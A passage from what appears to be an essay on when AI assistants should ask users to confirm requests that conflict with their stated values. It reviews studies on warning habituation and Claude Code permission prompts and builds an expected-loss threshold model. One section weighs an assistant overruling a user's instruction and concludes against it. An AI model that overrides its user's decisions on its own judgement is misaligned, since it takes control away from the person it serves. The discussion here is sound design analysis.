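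The drop in checking could well carry over to confirmation questions. Suppose Dana confirms that she wants to cancel tonight's gift, and the assistant also cancels her monthly £10 donation to the same sanctuary. Dana has just discussed the cancellation, so she may only glance at the receipt. Zheng and colleagues' participants most often let through mistakes like this one, which are close to the subject of the question. Nobody has tested whether confirmation questions have this effect, and a question that expresses doubt might instead make people more watchful. Until someone does, an assistant that asks should check its own work especially carefully afterwards, because the user may check it less carefully.

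### Asking people to reconsider an angry reply

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, on Twitter replies that an algorithm had scored as offensive. When a user pressed the button to send such a reply, a screen showed them the text and asked whether they wanted to review it first. They could send it unchanged, edit it or delete it.

The experiment ran for six weeks in 2021 and included 219,052 users. A random half saw the prompt, at most twice a day. The algorithm was fairly accurate. Human annotators checked a sample of the replies, and the majority judged 95% of them toxic.

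When prompted, users sent 69% of the replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. On the first prompt, they cancelled 11%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 became less offensive, 60 stayed as offensive as before and 3 became more offensive. Those that stayed the same often had no important changes or only had asterisks added to a swear word. Cancellations and revisions that made a reply less offensive together accounted for about 17% of the replies.

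The prompt also affected what people wrote later. Among the users who saw it, 4.3% fewer wrote a second offensive reply than in the comparison group, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Their total number of replies didn't fall. The prompt seems to have changed how some of them behaved, because these results are hard to explain if it only revealed what people already intended.

Katsaros and his co-authors hoped to learn about regret from deletions. If the prompt stopped people from posting things they would regret, they should later delete fewer tweets. Users in both groups deleted about 18 tweets each, but the experiment could have missed the effect entirely. The result therefore gives almost no information about regret, and it doesn't show that the cancelled replies weren't lapses. Each user in the prompted group wrote about two offensive replies and cancelled 9% of them, or less than 0.2 replies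 per user. Even if the writers would later have deleted every one of those, the average would have fallen by less than 0.2, and the margin of error was about 0.8.

The Twitter study also gives little information about the put-off rate. Katsaros and colleagues didn't study why people sent, revised or cancelled their replies, and they point out that someone defending themselves against an insult might find the prompt unjustified. Twitter's users had never told the company that they wanted to be polite, so someone who cancelled may have been returning to their own values, or may have worried about what Twitter would do.

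### Pausing before opening an app

People who use the phone app "one sec" have at least asked to be interrupted. They choose which other apps they want to open less often, usually social media. Whenever they try to open a chosen app, one sec shows a message, makes them wait a few seconds, and then lets them continue or turn back. A user who installs it has made a rule for their own later behaviour, like the programmer who told an assistant not to hand over finished code.

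Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks and found that they turned back on an average of 36% of their attempts to open an app. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, found a similar share, 33%, across 1.3 million attempts by 1,039 people who were already using one sec. Riedel works for the company that makes the app, which has an interest in these results, and one sec's research page names Grüning as its lead scientist.

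These users were more likely than Twitter's to have been caught in lapses, because they had said in advance which habit they wanted to break. In the six-week study, they were also more satisfied with their app use afterwards than before, though people who have just tried to change a habit may be inclined to say that the effort helped. Their satisfaction also doesn't show which of the thousands of individual decisions to turn back were right.

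One user in the longer study said that they opened the app despite the pause when they were looking for something specific, but that when they were only bored it was easier to do something else. For that user, the pause had a high catch rate and a low put-off rate. Another user had left Snapchat off the list because they often needed to open it quickly to take a picture. This suggests that the pause does get in the way of things people mean to do, and that they will avoid it where it does. Dana could do the same only if the assistant let her choose which subjects it asks about.

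*Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), by the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, provides evidence on the same point from outside the company, although the study used the same app. The randomised experiment compared prompts to reflect, prompts to plan and simple waiting among 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Social media use fell considerably, and the teenagers didn't feel that they were missing out or that the apps had become worse to use. If the pauses had often stopped them from doing things they cared about, some of them would probably have complained. But a teenager who never opened a friend's message may not know what they missed.

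Grüning and his co-authors also tested which part of the interruption changes behavior. In a separate experiment, 500 people decided whether to watch social media videos. An explicit option to turn back reduced viewing the most. A short delay also reduced it, but a message encouraging people to deliberate had no effect.

So people may back out mainly because someone has offered them an easy way to do so. If that is true of confirmation questions, the "no" button matters more than the reminder about animal welfare. That would also be a reason for caution, because someone who meant the request could back out just as easily. But a reminder in Dana's own words might have more effect than a general message, which the experiment didn't test.

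### Showing people their own rule

The economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran an experiment structured very much like Dana's case, reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. A well-known rule of this kind is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries, and some of their choices broke rules they had endorsed. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider, many changed their choices to fit the rule.

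The participants had stated a rule, broken it and then seen the rule and the violation side by side. They could have given up the rule, as Dana could by editing her profile, but many kept it. This suggests that a fair number of contradictions are mistakes by people's own standards, and that a simple reminder can reveal them.

This result doesn't translate directly into a catch rate, for two reasons. First, people may find it harder to disown a rule of logic than a ranking of animal welfare over price, since few want to be inconsistent but many have good reasons to save money. Second, the procedure may have steered people. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that only a handful of studies have tested whether such violations are mistakes, and that their methods all involve some "education" or "preaching". Someone who has just endorsed a rule in front of an experimenter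 and then hears that they broke it may change their choice to avoid looking foolish. Dana could feel the same pressure when an assistant quotes her profile to her.

### Whether someone in a lapse will just say yes

One objection to confirmation questions is that the person being asked is the one least able to judge. Dana is furious when she cancels the gift, and she will still be furious ten seconds later when the assistant asks her to confirm. She will say yes, and the question will only have annoyed her further.

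The Twitter results give this objection some support. The prompt was designed for people in the heat of the moment, yet users stood by about 83% of the replies that triggered it, either sending them unchanged or making edits that didn't soften them. If half of those replies were lapses, the prompt caught only about a third of the lapses, even if every reply that users cancelled or softened was a lapse. But people who went on to write five or more offensive replies were as likely to cancel the first one as people who wrote only one, so even users who regularly lost their temper or meant to offend sometimes took the chance to stop.

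A much larger share of people turned back with one sec, and one reason may be that their lapses were of a different kind. Opening Instagram out of habit is absent-minded, and a pause of a few seconds is enough to make someone notice what they are doing, but anger lasts longer than that. If this is right, a question would work better when Dana reorders the usual cheap eggs without thinking than when she cancels the gift in a rage, even though the gift matters more. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including that the users of one sec had chosen to be interrupted.

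The objection is much weaker for jokes, tests and forged messages. If Dana was joking, she will say so. If a stranger planted the instruction in an email, Dana never wanted to cancel anything, and she will nearly always tell the assistant that if the question reaches her. But if a flatmate has picked up the tablet, the flatmate will answer the question too. So an assistant that suspects someone else is giving the orders should ask Dana through another channel, such as her phone.

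The catch rate is thus an average over very different kinds of lapses, and the studies are consistent with a wide range of catch rates even for the people they observed. The table below uses the formula from the start of this section to show the full range of catch and put-off rates that could have produced each of three results, first if 10% of the requests were lapses and then if half were. For Yang's study, the figure is the drop in letters sent between the compliant and the consent conditions.

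| Result | Backed out | If 10% were lapses | If 50% were lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter replies cancelled | 9% | h 0–90%, d 0–10% | h 0–18%, d 0–18% |
| Letters not sent in Yang's consent condition | 27.6% | h 0–100%, d 20–31% | h 0–55%, d 0–55% |
| Attempts abandoned with one sec | 36% | h 0–100%, d 29–40% | h 0–72%, d 0–72% |

Twitter's low figure is compatible with an excellent catch rate if few of the replies were lapses. Higher figures aren't necessarily better. If only one request in ten is a lapse, they must include people who meant what they said. The true share of lapses is probably far above 10% for one sec, since its users installed it to break a habit. For an assistant that questions ordinary requests, 10% may be too high. If 10% of requests are lapses and a third of the assistant's users back out, at least a quarter of the people who meant their request have given it up.

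## How repeated confirmations lose their effect

Catch rates and put-off rates can change as an assistant keeps asking for confirmation. Dana may read the first confirmation question carefully but answer the twentieth without taking it in. If so, she may say "yes" just as automatically when the assistant asks about the £5,000 gift.

One cause is habituation. Most of the research in this section relies on the theory that the brain forms a model of something it has seen, compares what it sees later with that model, and responds less when the two match. This happens automatically, so people can habituate to a warning even if they intend to take warnings seriously.

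People also click through prompts for other reasons. Dana may have noticed that the assistant's questions are nearly always pointless and decided to say yes to all of them. Or she may be busy and want the question out of the way. The assistant sees the same "yes" in each case, but each cause needs a different remedy.

| Why Dana says yes | What would reveal it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | She doesn't notice when the question changes | Ask less often, or make the question look different |
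| Judgement that the questions are usually wrong | She can explain why she ignores them | Ask only when a lapse is more likely |
| Hurry | She answers more carefully at a quieter moment | Wait for a pause in what she is doing |

A developer who misjudges why confirmations have lost their effect can make the problem worse. If Dana has correctly concluded that the questions are pointless, making them bright red will only annoy her more.

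### What repetition does to attention

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people security warnings repeatedly while recording their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after the second exposure and kept falling.

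That study couldn't show whether attention recovers overnight. To find out, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days (*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*). Each day the participants looked at 260 images of warnings and ordinary software windows for three seconds each and rated how severe the warnings were. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot.

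*Tuning Out Security Warnings* by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), the fuller account of this experiment, reports that the average number of eye fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Participants saw each warning four times a day. The average fell by about three quarters of a fixation between the first and fourth showings, then recovered about half of that overnight. The brain scans also showed some recovery on most mornings, but the researchers detected none on the last.

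Looking less at a familiar warning doesn't necessarily lead to a worse decision, since people can recognise a stop sign at a glance, but it may make them miss a change. In an earlier online experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its text then changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

### Three weeks of app permissions

To find out whether people also make worse decisions, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues built an Android app store and had students use it on their own phones for three weeks. Every weekday, the students chose three of ten apps to install and rank. Before each installation, the store showed a screen listing the permissions the app requested.

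The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions: charging purchases to their credit card, deleting their photos, recording through the microphone at any time, or selling their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on the list and knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. Of the 134 who started, 102 took part for at least seven days. Together they saw 7,248 permission screens, about five a day each, and 2,695 of these included a forbidden permission.

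For 55 of the students, the screen had the same design every time. They refused 87% of the forbidden requests at the start and only 55% at the end. For the other 47, the design kept changing. The store had 16 versions, half of them animated, and brought in a new set of four every four days. These students also refused 87% at the start, but still refused 76% at the end.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional screen lowered the odds of refusing a forbidden request by about 2.7% when the design stayed the same and 1.2% when it changed. A day's rest roughly doubled the odds of refusing, though that estimate is imprecise, and the decline continued anyway.

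The refusal rate in this experiment corresponds to Dana's catch rate, h. If h started at 60% and declined as the refusal rate did for the students who saw one design, it would be about 53% after ten questions and 28% after fifty. An assistant that asks once a week would take almost a year to reach fifty questions, and Dana's attention would have more time to recover between them, so the real decline would probably be slower.

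Installing a risky app never harmed the students, so some may have decided that the warnings were empty. This "crying wolf" effect is a form of judgement, and it could explain part of the decline in both groups. It can't easily explain the 21-percentage-point gap between them at the end, because neither group was harmed. That gap is good evidence that a warning's appearance matters. However, a red or shaking screen may also make a danger seem more serious, so reduced habituation may not explain the whole gap.

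It is also unclear whether the changing designs made people better at telling risky apps from safe ones, because the analysis covered only the forbidden requests. A shaking screen might have scared students away from harmless apps as well as risky ones.

In the experiment, the list of permissions varied from app to app, even for the students whose screen always had the same design. These students had to read the list to answer correctly, yet they refused fewer and fewer forbidden requests. Changing the words without changing the design was evidently not enough to keep them careful, which matters a lot for AI assistants.

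### Habituation to other prompts

Dana may stop paying attention to an assistant's questions even if it asks them very rarely, because she sees so many other prompts. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues cite a study of 40,191 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day. They ran an experiment in 2019 to test whether habituation to everyday notifications carries over to a warning that people have never seen.

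The researchers recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, with ten seconds for each picture. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" in a small box that reported their score. Some people saw a security warning after their first picture, before any of these boxes. Others saw it after 15 pictures and 14 boxes. The researchers used four warnings, two of which looked much like the score box.

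The warning that looked most like the score box was a request to use the person's location. The published odds imply that about 25% of people clicked through it when it came first, and about 46% when it came after 14 score boxes. The share rose from about 25% to 39% for the other similar warning, which was about installing a browser extension, but the evidence for that increase is weaker. The two warnings that looked different showed no detectable increase.

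To check whether people were just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. These participants responded no faster to the duck after 14 boxes than after none, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the result.

The comparison between similar and different warnings is less reliable. The warnings also called for different actions, and only about 3% of people clicked through the warning about saving a program file. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a large relative increase in such a small share.

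A later paper, also titled *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025), reports three more experiments, two in the field and one using fMRI. The results support the conclusion that habituation to notifications carries over to warnings, and the researchers caution that this may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Giving warnings a distinct appearance reduced the problem, as did having people respond to them in a different way.

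Suppose the assistant asks Dana to confirm every delivery slot, substitution and payment in a box with two buttons. By the time it asks about the gift, which is its first question about her values, she may have pressed the left-hand button two hundred times. If the question appears in the same box, she may press that button again out of habit. It would be safer to keep the box for routine matters and ask about the gift in a visibly different way.

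### Asking at a bad moment

Being busy can also lead a person to click through a prompt they have never seen before. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied this in two experiments in *More Harm Than Good?*. In the first, 24 people lay in an fMRI scanner and answered permission warnings after learning which permissions were malicious. They disregarded 7.4% of the warnings when they had nothing else to do, 22.9% when they had to keep a seven-digit code in mind, and 8.8% when the warning came just after they had finished with the code.

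The scans suggest a reason. While people held the code in mind, their medial temporal lobe, a region needed for recalling learned facts, was less active. The people whose activity dropped most also tended to have the largest increases in disregarded warnings.

For the second experiment, the researchers worked with Google engineers on a real Chrome message that offers to remove unwanted software. They paid 856 people to watch a short video and describe it on a website. Each person saw the message once, at one of nine moments.

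| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While copying a code to another page | 87% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While typing | 78% |
| On the way to close the window | 74% |
| On moving to another website | 46% |
| When the first page opened | 45% |
| After the video | 44% |
| While the site processed the video | 24% |
| While a page loaded | 22% |

Repetition can't explain these differences, because nobody saw the message twice. Timing alone changed the share of people who ignored it by as much as 65 percentage points, a larger effect than habituation had in any of the experiments above.

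Participants could leave the Chrome message on the screen and carry on. Dana can't do that if the assistant won't cancel the gift until she answers, so a badly timed question is more likely to get a careless "yes". The experiment with the seven-digit code is a better guide to that case, and the effect there was smaller but still substantial.

The assistant can often wait to ask. If Dana is dictating a list of eight errands and the cancellation is the third, the assistant can ask when she finishes, as long as that is well before midnight. Waiting would do little good if she had habituated to the questions or decided they were worthless.

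### When ignoring a prompt is reasonable

If only 2% of apparent changes are lapses, about six out of seven changes flagged by even a good detector will be intentional. After a few months of such questions, Dana will have learned that she nearly always meant what she said. It is then sensible for her to save time by quickly answering "yes" about the eggs, and making the question more noticeable would not give her a better reason to read it.

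Some people respond to an unreliable alarm about as often as it turns out to be right. Psychologists call this *probability matching* and have observed it in laboratory studies of alarms. If one question in seven concerns a real lapse and Dana reconsiders one question in seven more or less at random, she will reconsider only a seventh of her lapses.

For a person who behaves like this, better targeting helps in two ways, because more of the questions are worth asking and the person pays attention to more of them. If a share P of the questions concern real lapses, Dana reconsiders the same share of all questions, so the share that catch a lapse is at most P × P. When P is 14%, that is at most about 2 questions in every 100. If the assistant asks more selectively and P rises to 47%, the limit rises to about 22 in 100.

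Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions. Doctors dismiss many of these alerts for good reasons, such as when they already know about the interaction and are monitoring the patient. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed hundreds of alerts may also have stopped reading them, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether the doctor considered a particular alert or dismissed it out of habit.

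People don't click through every web browser warning by reflex. In data from the early 2010s covering more than 25 million warnings, Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and phishing, while Chrome users continued past 70% of the warnings about insecure connections. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues reported that Chrome users continued past a fifth of malware warnings, and examined whether people's browsing history helps explain which warnings they ignore. If habituation had made people indifferent to all warnings, all of these rates should be high.

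But the lower rates don't rule out habituation, since people see malware warnings less often. Vance and colleagues point to a finding that people heeded the most common type of connection warning least and answered it fastest. That is consistent with both habituation and judgement, because people who see a warning constantly and come to no harm have good reason to think it is usually a false alarm.

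Researchers can try to separate these explanations by asking people. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about why they had or hadn't heeded a real warning they had just seen. Asking immediately avoids errors of memory, but someone who clicked automatically may not know why and may make up a plausible reason.

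Software can at least stop repeating a warning once a person has judged it a false alarm. Weinberger and Felt, then at Google, studied how long a browser should remember that someone chose to ignore a warning, and found four different policies among the eight major browsers they examined. They argue that repeating a warning the user thinks is false makes the browser less trustworthy and brings no security benefit. But people also change their minds, and a browser that remembers the choice forever can make a mistaken one permanent.

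The same trade-off applies to Dana's answers. If she says money is tight and she wants the cheap eggs, the assistant shouldn't ask again next Tuesday. But it also shouldn't treat that answer as permission to cancel donations, or assume it still holds two years later.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest recent set of figures comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and running software on a developer's computer, which can ask the developer for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

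Most of the commands are probably safe, and approving a safe command is correct, so the 97% doesn't show how carefully people read. The 39% is encouraging for questions about what the user wants, but it doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. A plan is more likely than a single command to differ from what a developer had in mind, and rejecting it may be a convenient way to ask for changes.

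Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

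Habituation would produce this decline, but so would fatigue or growing trust in a program that had caused no trouble for 50 prompts. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who saw the prompt late may have differed from the others from the start, for instance by clicking faster.

The low catch rate early in the session is harder to blame on repetition, because about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many prompts. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their everyday work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so many may have assumed, correctly, that approving the command would do no damage.

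The students in the app store experiment started at 87%. They had just passed a quiz on what to refuse, and they could lose course credit. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but they suggest that knowing what to look for and having something at stake can matter more than the number of earlier prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts when it published these figures. It was about to replace most manual approvals with an automatic check by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The result is still hard to dismiss, though a developer protecting their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%.

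Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. If too many questions about eggs lead Dana to turn off all confirmation questions, the catch rate for the gift falls to zero.

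Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, also write that frequent prompts lead people to approve everything blindly or to let an agent run unchecked, although they don't measure how often this happens. They add that a prompt may show an ordinary command for building a program, with no sign that a malicious component will read the user's private keys. Someone who reads every word will still approve it, and the approval will look like inattention. A confirmation question such as "Cancel the gift?" can fail in the same way if it leaves out the matching funds.

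### From permission screens to conversation

These experiments all used warnings, notifications or permission prompts. A confirmation question in a conversation should be rarer, the assistant can word it differently each time, and it concerns the user's own values. Each difference could slow habituation, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The strongest argument is that these confirmations would be rare. The students saw about five permission screens a day and some testers saw more than 50 prompts in a session, whereas an assistant might ask Dana to confirm a change of values once a month. Attention partly recovered after a single day, so a month should help more, though none of the experiments tested a gap that long. But Dana sees many other prompts in that month, and the Batman experiment suggests that her habits with those could carry over to the confirmations about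 her values.

Fresh wording probably helps less than one might expect, since the students didn't stay careful when a familiar screen showed new text. A language model's questions may also be more alike than their wording suggests. "Your profile puts animal welfare first. Do you still want the cheapest?" and "You've said you prefer trains. Shall I book the flight anyway?" are about different things, but after a few such questions Dana will recognise the pattern within the first few words. In a chat window, the question also looks like everything else the assistant writes, including the routine "Shall I go ahead?"

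The effect of asking about someone's own values is the hardest to predict. Most people have no strong feelings about browser extensions, but Dana cares about hens, and a reminder in her own words might hold her attention for longer. It might also irritate her more each time. None of these experiments reminded people of a value they had stated themselves, so they provide no evidence either way.

Some evidence suggests that an interruption can keep working after many repetitions. In the longer study of the app one sec, users averaged about 1,250 attempts each to open an app and still turned back on a third of them. That average could hide a decline over time, and the users had chosen to be interrupted. One sec also makes people wait, which still works on someone who has stopped reading the message. A question in a conversation doesn't have that effect if Dana can dismiss it with one tap.

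If habituation sets in, it should lower the put-off rate along with the catch rate, because someone who says yes to everything never abandons a genuine update. The questions about eggs would then do little direct harm, and their main harm would be to make Dana less attentive to the question about the gift. A researcher could measure this effect by having an assistant ask one group of users a routine confirmation question every few days and another group none. After two months, the assistant would ask everyone to confirm a request they had never made. The difference between the shares of each group who noticed would show how much the routine questions had reduced users' attention.

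## Setting the threshold for asking

An assistant that puts the chance of a lapse at 31% still has to decide whether that is high enough to question Dana. That depends on how bad each mistake would be and how well questions work. One way to decide is to estimate the average harm from each option and choose the one with the least.

The calculation uses six quantities:

- p, the probability that the request is a lapse
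- L, the loss from acting on a lapse
- G, the loss from blocking a genuine update
- c, the cost of a question to the person who answers it
- h, the catch rate
- d, the put-off rate

L, G and c must be measured in the same unit. In the examples below, asking Dana a question counts as a loss of 0.5, so a loss of 50 is as bad as 100 needless questions.

If the assistant complies, Dana loses out only when the request was a lapse. If it holds to the earlier value, she loses out only when she meant the request. If it asks, she always pays c, and she also bears L for any lapse that the question fails to catch and G for any genuine update that she abandons because of it. On average:

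cost of complying = pL

cost of holding = (1 − p)G

cost of asking = c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)dG

Compared with complying, asking saves phL by catching lapses, and it adds c + (1 − p)dG. The saving is larger when

p > (c + dG) / (hL + dG)

The right-hand side is the asking threshold. Comparing asking with holding gives an upper limit, and asking is the cheaper of those two when

p < ((1 − d)G − c) / ((1 − h)L + (1 − d)G)

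### The eggs and the gift

Suppose c is 0.5, h is 0.4 and d is 0.1. For the eggs, let L and G both be 2, so either mistake is as bad as four needless questions. For the gift, let L be 50, because the matching funds disappear at midnight. Let G be 20, assuming Dana wants her £5,000 back but could probably get the sanctuary to refund it. All these figures are illustrative.

The asking threshold for the eggs is (0.5 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.70. For the gift it is (0.5 + 2) / (20 + 2), or 0.11. With a 31% chance of a lapse, the average costs are:

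| Option | Eggs | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.62 | 15.50 |
| Ask | 1.01 | 11.18 |
| Hold to the earlier value | 1.38 | 13.80 |

The assistant should therefore buy the eggs and ask about the gift, even though a lapse is equally likely in both cases. A question about the eggs would prevent an average loss of 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 that Dana loses by answering it.

The assistant shouldn't question every large gift. If Dana adds "I've thought about this" and the chance of a lapse falls to 2%, the expected loss is 1.0 from complying and about 3.1 from asking. At the 10% base rate, the two are nearly equal, at 5.0 for complying and 5.3 for asking.

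For the eggs, no value of p makes asking the best of all three options. Asking beats complying only above 0.70 and beats holding only below 0.43, so the two ranges don't overlap. More generally, asking has its best chance at the point where complying and holding cost the same, which is p = G / (L + G). It is the cheapest option there only if

c < (h − d) × LG / (L + G)

For the eggs, the right-hand side is 0.3 and the burden of asking is 0.5. For the gift, the right-hand side is about 4.3. The formula also implies that if h equals d, asking is never the best of the three options, however high the stakes, because the question stops people at the same rate whether or not they meant what they said.

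### Why holding may not be the assistant's choice

For the gift, holding has a lower expected loss than complying once p, the probability of a lapse, passes 0.29, and a lower expected loss than asking once p passes 0.36. By this calculation, an assistant that thought a lapse 40% likely should let the gift go through without asking Dana, even though she probably meant to cancel it.

G covers only Dana's money, but an assistant that holds also overrules her about what to do with that money. A developer could count being overruled as an additional loss. If this raised the total loss from 20 to 60, holding would beat asking only above 0.65. But a large enough L would still outweigh any such addition, so the assistant could overrule Dana whenever it thought the stakes were high enough.

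It seems better to treat authority as a limit on which options the assistant may consider. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a framework in which an agent may take an outside action only if it knows it has authorisation, though it may ask for authorisation when it doesn't know. The same idea applies to holding. Dana wrote her line about animal welfare as guidance, and nothing in it authorises the assistant to disobey her. The assistant may therefore only comply or ask, so only the threshold for asking matters. It would then ask even about the eggs if it thought a lapse 80% likely.

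The programmer who told an assistant not to hand over finished code authorised it to hold. For a rule like that, all three options are open and the upper limit also matters.

### The price of attention

So far c has covered only a question's immediate effects on Dana, the seconds it takes and the irritation it causes. But each question can also leave her less attentive to the next one. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), a paper on security prompts, treats the attention used up by needless prompts as a negative externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the party that causes it. A shopping app that keeps interrupting Dana makes her less careful with her bank's warnings, and the app's developer has little reason to care.

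The paper discusses a Pigovian tax on attention, a charge meant to make whoever causes a harm take it into account. An assistant can apply the same idea to itself by adding a term to c that accounts for future attention.

Suppose this penalty is 2, which raises c to 2.5. The threshold for the gift rises from 0.11 to 0.20, which is still below 31%, so the assistant still asks. A question about the eggs would now do more harm than the worst mistake it could prevent, so the assistant should never ask it.

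The app store experiment gives a rough idea of whether a penalty of 2 for asking is reasonable. If one more question had the same effect as one more screen of the unchanging design, it would lower a catch rate from 40% to about 39.3%. That would add about 0.1 to Dana's average loss on each later decision like the gift, so a penalty of 2 corresponds to about twenty such decisions. Few people face that many in a short time, and attention partly recovers in between. A penalty of 2 is therefore probably too high for an assistant that rarely asks, but it may be about right for one that asks every day, if enough of the later decisions are important.

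Suppose that the put-off rate is also 0.3 instead of 0.1. This is plausible, because Yang's results imply a rate between 20% and 31% if one in ten of the cancellations was a lapse. The threshold rises to 0.33, and at 31% the assistant should comply.

| Figures for the gift | Asking threshold | Comply or ask at p = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.11 | Ask |
| Question costs 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.14 | Ask |
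| Attention price of 2 | 0.20 | Ask |
| Catch rate of 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 0.21 | Ask |
| Put-off rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 0.25 | Ask |
| Attention price of 2 and put-off rate of 0.3 | 0.33 | Comply |

For a decision this large, the time it takes to answer hardly matters. The put-off rate matters much more, although developers may never measure it. The threshold depends on h and L only through their product, and on d and G only through theirs. Overestimating the catch rate, h, by a factor of two therefore distorts the threshold as much as overestimating the loss, L, by the same factor. A developer can probably guess how bad a cancelled gift would be to within a factor of two or three. The catch rate is far less certain, so better evidence on h and d would improve the threshold more than a finer estimate of the stakes.

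A developer who can't decide how much weight to give users' attention may only need to find the weight at which the decision would change. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to AI agents that handle customer service requests for simulated users. Each optional question counts as 1 unit of attention, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking. Human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the score 75% of the time about which conversation took more.

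Across eight models, agents with no limit on questions scored 49.4 out of 100 for task success and 29.5 out of 100 for demand on users' attention. Limits of one to three questions lowered success by 4.7 points, to 44.7, and demand on attention by 15.8 points, to 13.7. The limit is therefore worthwhile only for someone who would give up more than about 0.3 points of success to reduce the demand on attention by one point.

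For Dana's gift at 31%, asking is better than complying as long as the attention burden is below about 4.3. If the put-off rate is 0.3, the burden has to be below about 1.6. The developer only has to judge whether the true burden is above or below that figure, which is much easier than finding its exact value.

### Two thresholds in an email program

The idea of using probability to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing dates back to at least 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on this estimate, it opened the calendar, asked whether they wanted it, or did nothing.

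Horvitz assigned each option one value for when the user wants the service and another for when they don't. Each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. The thresholds are the points where these lines cross, and they move when circumstances change. For instance, someone concentrating on other work minds an unwanted calendar window more, so the program should be surer that they want one before opening it.

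Under the original figures for the gift, the assistant would, in Horvitz's terms, act if it was at least 89% sure that Dana meant the cancellation, ask between 64% and 89%, and do nothing below that. But Dana has given an instruction, so doing nothing means disobeying it, whereas LookOut's users hadn't asked for an appointment and could still open the calendar themselves.

This also affects how the assistant should treat silence. LookOut withdrew its question if nobody answered, which did little harm. If Dana's assistant withdraws its question at midnight, the gift goes through against her instruction. Suppose one person in five never sees the question, whether or not they have lapsed. If the assistant treats silence as withdrawing the instruction, the catch rate rises to 0.52, but the put-off rate rises to 0.28 and the asking threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.19. If it treats silence as confirmation,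 the rates fall to 0.32 and 0.08 and the threshold is 0.12. On these figures, carrying out the instruction at the deadline barely changes the threshold, and it follows Dana's last instruction.

### Letting a model calculate the value of a question

Horvitz's program had only one possible question, about one service, but a language model can ask almost anything, so it also has to choose what to ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model list the things a user might want and give each a probability. For each possible question, the model generates answers the user might give, updates the probabilities, and estimates how much the question would improve its final choice. It subtracts a fixed penalty per question to get a score, and asks the highest-scoring question only if that score is positive.

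Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information method on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Two of the guessing games show why the stakes matter. The reward for a correct diagnosis was ten times the reward for naming the right animal, and the penalty for each question was the same. In the diagnosis game, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence ended after nine questions with the wrong answer, while the value-of-information method continued for four more and got it right. In the animal game, both reached the same answer, but the confidence rule took seventeen questions and the value-of-information method took eight. The researchers picked this pair of games to illustrate how the method works, so the pair isn't evidence of how often it does better.

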